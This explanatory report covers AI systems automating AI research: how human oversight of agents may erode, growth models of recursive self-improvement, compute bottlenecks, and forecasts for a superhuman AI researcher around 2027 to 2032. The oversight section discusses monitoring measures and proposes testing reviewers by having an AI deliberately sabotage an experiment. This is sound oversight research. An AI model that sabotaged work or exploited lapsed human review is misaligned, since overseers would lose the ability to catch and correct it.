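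Better tools could make checking easier. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave extensive logs of their work and that companies can monitor them continuously, which few employees would accept. They compare the result to programming languages, which let programmers control what their programs do even though most never read the machine instructions their code becomes. The comparison works well for tasks with a precise specification, but nobody has rules for judging whether a research result deserves trust that are as clear as a compiler's rules for translating a program.

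### Why their role might shrink anyway

None of these reasons guarantees that people will keep making the decisions. A company may know that it should check more carefully and still decide that it can't accept the delay. Anthropic describes an enormous incentive to quietly break an agreement to pause, because whoever continues could take the lead. The same incentive applies to human review. If one company lets its agents run experiments overnight without approval and nothing goes wrong, its rivals will find it harder to keep waiting until morning for a person to approve theirs.

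OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is worried about the dangers of faster progress. On the weekend OpenAI published its usage data, he called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Falling error rates also make checking look less worthwhile. Suppose checking an agent's change takes $100 of a person's time, a missed mistake costs $4,000, and the person catches half of all mistakes. Checking saves money if more than 5% of changes contain a mistake. If the rate falls to 1%, checking costs five times as much as it saves, and a company that considers only costs will stop checking.

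The same calculation supports keeping people involved in the biggest decisions. If one plan in a thousand contains a mistake that would waste a $500 million training run, and people catch half of those mistakes, reviewing each plan is worth $250,000 on average. So companies will probably stop checking routine code well before they stop discussing what to train. Chan and colleagues add that faster progress could raise the stakes of each decision, because the next model might be a much larger jump in capability. The need for human review could therefore grow even as AI makes fewer mistakes.

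Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over mid-task has fallen steadily for a year, including on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's better test results suggest that it is making fewer mistakes, which would explain the decline. But people also make fewer corrections when they check work less closely. A company that relied on this rate alone could conclude that Claude had become more reliable when its staff had only become less attentive.

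People may also lose the knowledge they need to direct the work. Researchers develop judgment partly by running experiments themselves and finding out why they fail. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This saves everyone time, but the researchers may learn less about the systems they use. In ten years, most of the people at a company with the authority to reject an AI system's plan could be unable to say what is wrong with it.

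Some observers expect people to keep directing the research for only a very short time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi discusses METR's findings at Anthropic and argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. thezvi also acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could appear, or companies could choose to stop.

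The extrapolation is too simple to settle the question, because METR measured how fast models improve on well-specified tasks, and choosing a company's goals is among the least well-specified parts of research. Still, AI systems have recently caught up with experts at choosing experiments to reach a fixed goal. Companies will be tempted to let them choose the smaller goals as well, then somewhat larger ones. A company may hand over its research this way without ever deciding to, and people could keep approving every major plan long after they have stopped changing any of them.

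### How to tell whether people are leaving the loop

There is little public evidence on this. Toner and colleagues say it depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic has said it will publish its new figures regularly, which should help, but its index measures who does the work and doesn't show how well people supervise it. The index could count a task as "leads" whether a researcher checks the work for an hour or approves it without reading it.

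Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of automation and its effects. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if people spend as much time checking as before, for example if agents produce more work or make more consequential decisions. The following seven measurements bear most directly on whether people still direct the research.

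| Measurement | Sign that people are leaving the loop |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | They spend less time reviewing while AI produces more |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI increasingly sets research agendas or decides on training runs, with little human scrutiny |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | The list grows to include significant actions |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | More defects get through in work that people were supposed to check |
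| Number of AI researchers | It falls while research output keeps growing |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | It rises much faster than spending on staff |
| Results of people working with AI, compared with AI alone | People no longer improve the results |

Spending and staff numbers are fairly easy to collect but hard to interpret. A larger training run raises computing's share of spending even if people make every decision. OpenAI's heaviest users each consume about $1.75 million of computing over 250 working days, at customer prices. Yet they may be the ones who direct their agents most actively. A company could also hire more researchers while each has less influence over what its AI systems do.

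Permission lists and records of high-stakes decisions are more direct evidence of whether people are directing the research. Chan and colleagues think these, along with tracking researchers' time, are the most feasible ways for companies to start measuring oversight. People will probably keep approving training runs for a long time, so the records would be more useful if they showed what the AI system recommended, whether people changed it, and how the project turned out, as well as who approved the run. If people accept 99% of the recommendations, either the recommendations are very good or nobody is really examining them.

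Checking finished work for defects would help distinguish the two. A company could take a random sample of AI-generated code and analyses, have experts examine it thoroughly, and compare the defects they find with those the original reviewers caught. This would also show whether people are correcting Claude less often because its work has improved or because they are supervising it less carefully. Chan and colleagues think such retrospective checks would take the most effort of the oversight measurements they recommend to companies.

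A company could also test its reviewers by instructing an AI system to sabotage an experiment and seeing whether anyone notices. This would show whether the oversight system can catch a problem, though people may pay less attention on an ordinary working day.

Comparing the results of AI working alone with those of AI working with a person would be the best evidence of whether human direction can last. If people still improve the results, competition gives companies a reason to keep them. Once they no longer do, only rules, accountability and concern about safety would keep people in charge. The comparison would be slow for choosing research goals, because a company would have to wait to see which choices turned out well.

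## Would automated research keep accelerating itself?

If AI systems did all of AI research, each better system would add to the research workforce, but further improvements would also get harder to find. Progress would keep speeding up only if the workforce grew fast enough to make up for this. I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but the history of research gives some reason for doubt. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate, because the easiest discoveries came first.

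Most analyses focus on software, meaning the data, algorithms and training methods that get more out of a given set of chips. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, while new chips and data centers take years. A rapid feedback loop would therefore probably start with software.

### The growth model and its threshold

Forecasters usually adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *S* be the level of software, for example how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability, and let *R* be research effort. Software then improves at a proportional rate of

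*c* × *R*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra effort helps. With *λ* = 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *β* = 1, every doubling of *S* halves the growth rate unless research effort increases.

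While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *R* depends on *S*. If better software halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to

*S*^(*λ* − *β*)

This increases with *S* only if *λ* is larger than *β*, so that the ratio *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort. If the ratio is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at regular intervals.

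The table compares ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, with *β* set to 1. Both cases start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues take as the recent pace of software progress.

| Doubling of software | Months, if *λ*/*β* = 1.2 | Months, if *λ*/*β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Third | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Sixth | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Tenth | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| All ten together | 26 | 91 |

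Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. That takes a little over two years in the first case and seven and a half years in the second, so a ratio below 1 slows progress but doesn't stop it.

The table leaves out any jump in speed when research becomes fully automated, and that jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models. They get this figure by dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 that models produced on research tasks lasting up to eight hours.

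Suppose this workforce made software progress ten times as fast overnight. With a ratio of 0.8, the speedup would shrink from then on, but it would take over two years to disappear, and software would improve about 100,000-fold in the meantime. The same improvement would have taken more than six years at the old pace. Progress could therefore be dramatic for a time even if the research never became self-accelerating.

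### Estimates of the returns to research

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. Its authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with a software-driven intelligence explosion, relying mainly on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research.

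Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes a ratio below 1.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. Each doubling of software would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

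A *λ* of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that *λ* is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. The speed of the explosion also depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, which the ratio doesn't determine. Halving both exponents would leave the ratio unchanged, but progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

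The estimates have other weaknesses, most of which Chan and colleagues discuss themselves. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. This leaves out people in adjacent fields who contributed, and counts someone who wrote one minor paper in the field as much as someone who worked on nothing else.

Computing power was also growing rapidly in the years the data cover, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The Transformer, for example, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Crediting all of such a gain to software overestimates what researchers could achieve with a fixed set of chips. But most estimates leave out post-training and better tools for agents, so they don't count some of the progress researchers made.

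Another problem is that the estimates use training efficiency, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how much each model costs to run. If an improvement makes models smarter instead of cheaper, someone has to estimate how many extra researchers the added intelligence is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the two are proportional, which they call potentially questionable. A thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one, in which case a smarter model could be worth far more than this assumption implies.

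In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method and get a ratio of about 1. Around 2024, software efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of chips for experiments each roughly tripled every year. If three times the effort keeps producing three times the efficiency, ideas are getting harder to find at the same rate as effort is growing. This ratio counts chips as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that it would be lower for labour alone.

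The published estimates therefore lean slightly towards acceleration, but given their intervals, a ratio just below 1 would not be surprising. The estimates also come from a small group of people. Whitfill also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, and Chan's co-authors include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote one of the best-known reports arguing that a software explosion is possible.

### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

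The model so far leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips that now serve a few thousand people, they would spend a lot of time waiting to run experiments.

Economists often represent this with a constant-elasticity production function. Let *L* be AI labour and *C* the computing power available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. With equal weights, research effort is

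*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The exponent *ρ* determines how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. It is 1 if either can fully replace the other, and it becomes more negative as research depends more on having both. If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* approaches zero as labour grows without limit, so research effort can't exceed (½)^(1/*ρ*) times its starting level.

| *ρ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
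|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no limit |

With an exponent of −1, even unlimited AI labour would only double research effort. This would help only temporarily, because effort would stay at that level while ideas kept getting harder to find. Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research speed is a version of the last row with slightly different weights.

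Nobody has a good estimate of *ρ* for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) from how AI companies responded when the relative prices of researchers and chips changed. A company that buys many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper can probably replace one with the other easily. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

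The main disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Better software reduces the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, so a company that can keep learning from models of that ability can run more and more experiments on the same chips. *C* then effectively grows with *S*, and the cap rises. But companies also use better software to train better frontier models, and a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If experiments have to grow in step with frontier models, better software doesn't let the company run more of them. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible in that case.

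Researchers already use scaling laws to predict how a large model will perform from tests on very small ones, and AI might get better at this. But relying on such predictions is risky, since anyone who tested the Transformer only on tiny models would have underrated it.

Another reply to the compute objection is that better researchers get more out of each chip by picking better experiments. The formula leaves this out because it treats AI labour as more researchers of the same ability. On TasteVal, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. If that held across a whole company, *C* would effectively be 2.3, and the cap with an exponent of −1 would rise from 2 to 4.6.

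This is a good reply, though it depends on how far such savings can go. TasteVal's experiments were small, and the true figure could be barely above 1. The savings also end once a company has cut every useless experiment, because it still needs compute for the useful ones.

Running AI researchers also takes chips, which then can't be used for experiments, so a company would stop well short of the unlimited labour in the table. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

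Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the matter by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. But a small experiment might not be enough. In the formula above, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if *ρ* is −1, by 37% if it is −0.5 and by 41% if it is 0. A company would struggle to tell these apart, even though extra labour can at most double research effort if *ρ* is −1 and can raise it without limit if *ρ* is 0. To measure the difference, the company would have to give some teams ten or a hundred times the labour, which is only practical with AI agents.

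### How strong the loop is now

The feedback loop can matter before companies automate everything, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether present AI is already strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI would keep speeding up progress even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. An intelligence explosion would require this acceleration, but the acceleration could happen without an explosion.

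They express the loop in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the returns to research are about 1, each doubling of software efficiency has to double research effort to keep progress at the same rate. That works out to about 15% more research effort per point. If each point added more than that, progress would accelerate by itself.

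Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point adds by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period, and for the end they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. That works out to roughly 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

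The 9% average is more likely too high than too low. Anthropic suspects that its staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only one input to research. With Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift, each point would have added about 6%.

But a different estimate of software progress could change the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also list tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model, compared with threefold for pre-training. Assuming the same growth in research effort, the tenfold figure would put the returns to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% a point, below their own estimate of 9%.

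The threefold figure fits the rest of their calculation better than the tenfold one. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. That growth and threefold software progress should together raise the index by about 17 points a year, close to the 14 to 16 that Epoch AI observes. With tenfold software progress, the index should rise by about 25. This is weak evidence for the higher threshold, because several of the inputs could be wrong at once.

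METR's assessment of Anthropic, published seven weeks after Cunningham's paper, gives reasons to revisit the calculation's inputs. But the public version doesn't include the number most needed for the calculation, which is how much research effort each additional index point adds.

Even the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October wouldn't clearly pass the test. To average at least 15% a point, it would have to come from an improvement of 18 points or fewer. Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above the starting model, and Anthropic's newest internal model was presumably more than two points better than Opus 4.8.

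METR's measured acceleration suggests an even smaller average. AI made the search for better methods between 1.7 and 2.4 times as fast, according to the rough calculations in the earlier section on Anthropic. If progress is proportional to research effort, that is an average speedup of between 3% and 6% per point, over at least 16 points.

If AI only becomes really useful for research above some level of ability, we would expect a recent change that an average could hide. The staff's estimate doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest model. If fewer than five index points separate the two, the latest gains would have passed the 15% threshold. Emoji polls can't establish that the average is out of date, but they make it more plausible.

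METR's finding could also raise or lower the estimate of returns to research. Faster software progress would raise it. But companies are now putting far more AI labour into research, and if research effort has grown faster than progress, the returns have fallen. To tell which has happened, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Both Cunningham's and Chan's papers ask companies for this information.

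According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is probably the best evidence anyone outside the companies has on this, but Anthropic redacted it, as thezvi points out.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

A company can double its pace without being anywhere near the threshold, simply by hiring more people and buying more chips. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

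*χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of this benefit that reaches the next model after testing, review and training, and *σ* is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 20%, but people have time to check and use only 60% of what the AI produces, so the realized benefit is 12%. If progress also gets 10% harder, the reproduction number is 1.2, and each cycle amplifies the gain. If people could use only 40% of the AI's output, the number would be 0.8 and the effect would die away.

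This formula doesn't include the number of staff or chips. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, adding either speeds up progress but doesn't change whether it amplifies itself. Progress that has just crossed the threshold for amplifying itself also looks much like ordinary rapid progress at first. A steep line on a capabilities index is therefore poor evidence of whether progress is amplifying itself, which is another reason not to treat METR's doubling as proof that it is.

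Burtsev also shows that companies can cross the threshold together when none would do so alone. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's papers, tools and former employees, the combined number is 1.1. METR studied only Anthropic, so it couldn't have detected this. Anthropic redacted METR's report on the grounds that the details could speed up its rivals, and such spillovers make that reason somewhat more plausible.

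Burtsev's paper doesn't estimate the real reproduction number, and its scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts. It is mainly useful for showing which quantities companies would have to track.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way early acceleration could be misleading. AI may be very good at improving some parts of training and poor at others. By Amdahl's law, progress would speed up for a while and then stall because of the parts AI can't improve. They expect the biggest early gains where results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network, where checking takes many more.

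Such bottlenecks may not be permanent. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues, which finds that an explosion is possible in principle even if some tasks resist automation, as long as AI takes over the rest of software and hardware research quickly enough. Nobody yet knows which tasks would resist automation.

### How fast and how far an explosion could go

With a ratio of 1.2, the doublings in the growth model get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 35 months. No serious forecaster expects infinitely good software in three years, and the model must break down before that point. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it breaks down because improving an AI takes time.

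An AI system has to find an improvement, build it into a successor and wait for the successor to start work before the improvement speeds up research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. The standard model instead assumes that every tiny improvement speeds up research at once. If the generation time has any minimum, however short, only finitely many cycles fit into a year, so growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each cycle achieves. Growth can still be faster than exponential, which Ord thinks is the more likely form of an explosion.

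Generation times depend on what is being improved. An agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, pre-training a frontier model takes months, and inventing a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues suggest that repeatedly post-training one model might avoid some long training runs, but nobody knows how far this can go.

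In Ord's own picture, progress starts at the pace of human researchers and speeds up as AI shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, progress settles into steady exponential growth at machine speed, and eventually it levels off near some ceiling. The steady phase could still be extremely fast. If the shortest cycle took a month and each one doubled software efficiency, a year would bring a 4,096-fold improvement. Three-month cycles would bring only a 16-fold improvement, unless each more than doubled efficiency. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times for pre-training and post-training, which would be easier to measure than most of the quantities in these models.

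In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that a software explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gains from better software and more computing power combined, which software alone would have to match.

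At the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues use, three years of such progress equals about 11 doublings of software. With a ratio of 1.2 and no initial jump, these would take about 27 months. To fit them into a year, automated research would have to start at more than twice the recent pace, or at almost ten times that pace if the ratio were 0.8. The size of the initial jump matters about as much to Forethought's question as whether the ratio is above or below 1. That size depends heavily on how many experiments the AI researchers can run.

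Where an explosion would end is even less certain. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. Chan and colleagues add that in coding and mathematics, AI can generate its own practice problems and check its answers, while progress in biology may have to wait for slow, expensive experiments.

The measure of progress also affects what an explosion would mean. Most of these models track efficiency, so they describe a growing supply of AI labour but show little about whether the AI gets wiser. Ord points out that a time horizon could even rise to infinity without dramatic consequences, because it would only mean that an AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test. Unlimited efficiency might still leave AI weak in areas where no program can score the answer, such as choosing what to research. An AI workforce that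 was bad at this could work a thousand times as fast and still pursue the wrong questions.

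## When do forecasters expect fully automated AI research?

Several well-known forecasters now think AI could take over AI research in 2027, whereas most forecasts from earlier in 2026 were for 2028 or later. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might progress, changed its dates five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all six authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

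Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is worried about superintelligence, which would be more powerful than fully automated AI research. He gives about a one-in-three chance that it arrives within a year if companies don't slow down, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In February, Thomas Kwa's model put 99% automation of AI R&D much later, around 2032 (METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*).

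Other forecasts come from groups. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) estimates the probability of particular announcements by AI developers. The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions. The Metaculus dates used here come from its July 2026 list of questions on general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its latest dates are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

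| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the author | Presumably the same |
| Christiano, quoted by Zvi | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
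| Mowshowitz, in thezvi | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| FutureSearch | October 2026 | Google DeepMind reports reaching an alert threshold for AI research | About 31% by the end of 2027 | None stated |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None stated |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor unaided | About 30% by the end of 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
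| Forecasting Research Institute's panels | April–May 2026 | General AI, demandingly defined | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | It arrives before 2100 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Kwa, in METR | February 2026 | Over 99% automation of AI research and development | Median 2032 | Computing power and algorithms keep improving at about current rates |
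| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal, not a forecast |

Clark gave the 60% figure in his newsletter, and The Decoder reported the 30% figure. The claim that in October he moved his preferred year to 2027 comes second-hand from therandomarchivist, so his May figures are safer to use.

Greenblatt had doubled his estimate from about 15% and called his guesses unstable. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), an automated summary of an interview he gave in August, mentions 2030 or 2031 as a possible date for full automation. That would fit his spring estimate but is too vague to treat as a new forecast.

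### Different milestones

These dates differ partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project's first milestone is an automated coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. AI could reach this milestone while people still chose all the experiments.

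A superhuman AI researcher comes later. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. It could still have good reason to keep its researchers, because people working with AI might do better than AI alone.

Clark's milestone requires that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people. The system need not do this faster or better than a company's staff, and the company need not let it try. Clark expected the first demonstration within a year or two of May 2026, with a model below the frontier because frontier models cost far more and take many people to build.

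At Kwa's 99% automation, people would still do 1% of the work. By Amdahl's law, that 1% would limit the gain in labour to a factor of 100.

The panels forecast something much broader than automated AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could transform its own field long before it matched good judges or therapists. The panel's median expert gave only an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such AI exists before 2100. Combined with a median arrival date of 2050 if it does arrive, this implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

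Metaculus's criteria for the "first general AI system" also require it to assemble a model car, a task unrelated to research. Metaculus users forecast August 2028 for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone.

A company's claim to have reached a milestone can be disputed. FutureSearch gives a 43% chance that OpenAI's September announcement of an automated research intern satisfies a strict definition of the goal, mostly because that definition includes the word "autonomous". OpenAI's 2028 goal could be disputed for the same reason. OpenAI also writes that its reports on research acceleration should not be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

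Some forecasters disagree more than their similar probabilities make it seem. Christiano gives superintelligence by late 2027 about the same chance that Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, even though superintelligence is the harder milestone.

### How AI Futures gets to 2027

The AI Futures Project's main model, which has 33 adjustable inputs, originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be. In August, Lifland and colleagues listed two large weaknesses of this approach. Nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon takes less progress than the one before. Kwa found that changing the assumption about doublings could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

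The August version therefore added a method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, which doubles when uplift rises from 2 to 3. The forecasters estimate how long each doubling takes and continue the trend until it reaches the uplift they expect from an automated coder.

METR's report gave Lifland and colleagues a more direct input. They calculate from its estimates that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and they use several methods to forecast dates for fully automated AI research from this figure and related evidence.

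| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the main model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the changes in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
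| Use a simple explosion model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if software alone can drive an explosion |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method is the easiest to follow. It starts with estimates of how AI's research taste compared with people's in September 2026 and how much taste improves as models become more capable. It then assumes that models keep improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration, and calculates when their taste would reach the required level. The answer is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

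The forecast date depends heavily on the pace of progress. Suppose AI would have needed two years from September 2026 to reach the required level at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, the central estimate, it would get there in a little over 12 months, around the start of October 2027. At 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, it would get there in March 2028, and at 3 times, in May 2027. The date depends just as much on the starting gap. If the gap were four years of progress at the old pace, the central date would be October 2028.

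There is no solid measurement of how large this gap is or how fast it is closing. A forecaster who relied on TasteVal would put the gap near zero, while one who relied on the agents' failures on open research questions might think it would still take years to close.

The February date comes from a different procedure. The main model uses a range of plausible values for each input. The forecasters draw values from these ranges, run the model, and repeat this many times. They then keep only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In half of those runs, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027.

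This date is earlier than the taste method's because the remaining runs usually start with better taste, roughly that of a median human researcher in September 2026, and because they let AI accelerate progress further. The dates moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, though fast, is slower than in a typical run that matches only the November figure.

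The February date is the least convincing of the six. Even with Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of runs had AI speeding up progress this much by November, so filtering relies on rare runs. If something missing from the model caused the acceleration, those runs match METR's number for the wrong reasons and may predict later progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw that had made the model's predicted progress too slow but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

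The methods also share much of their evidence. METR's estimate, the automation levels and the staff's uplift all come from Anthropic, so if Anthropic's data exaggerate AI's contribution, most of the dates will be too early. The methods' agreement on 2027 is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be. The authors also published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

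The date given by the uplift per index point method depends on how much AI is assumed to have contributed in the past. If staff's reports of their uplift are accurate, the method gives December 2027. If AI contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier and all the acceleration has come since, it gives July. A smaller past contribution implies an earlier date because AI must then have become useful more quickly.

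### How Kwa gets to 2032

Kwa's model is a simpler and deliberately conservative version of the AI Futures model. He built it in about 15 hours, and it has eight inputs. It combines the growth model from the previous section with an equation for the share of the research that AI can do.

Let *S* be software efficiency, *C* the company's computing power, *L* its human labour and *f* the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Software improves at a proportional rate of

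(*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(−*β*)

People work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI handles half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, so the formula divides *L* by 1 − *f*. The exponents *α* and *ζ* describe how much extra labour and computing power help, and *β* again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The fraction of automated tasks then depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency:

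*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*/(*C* × *S*))^*v*)

Here *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly AI takes over more of them as it improves. As effective compute grows, *f* rises along an S-curve towards 1 but never reaches it.

In Kwa's model, better AI raises *f*, the share of tasks that AI can do. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so software progresses faster and AI improves further. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks, an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Kwa also assumes that until 2029 computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and staff doubles every year, and that both grow more slowly after that.

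A rough version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on *v*. It assumes that AI could do a third of the tasks in January 2026 and that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). The table uses the slowest, middle and fastest values in Kwa's range.

| 1/*v* | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% of tasks | Growth needed to go from a third to 99% | Date of 99% automation |
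|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 2,800-fold | February 2029 |
| 2.85 | 17-fold | 3.5 million-fold | November 2031 |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | 4.4 billion-fold | August 2034 |

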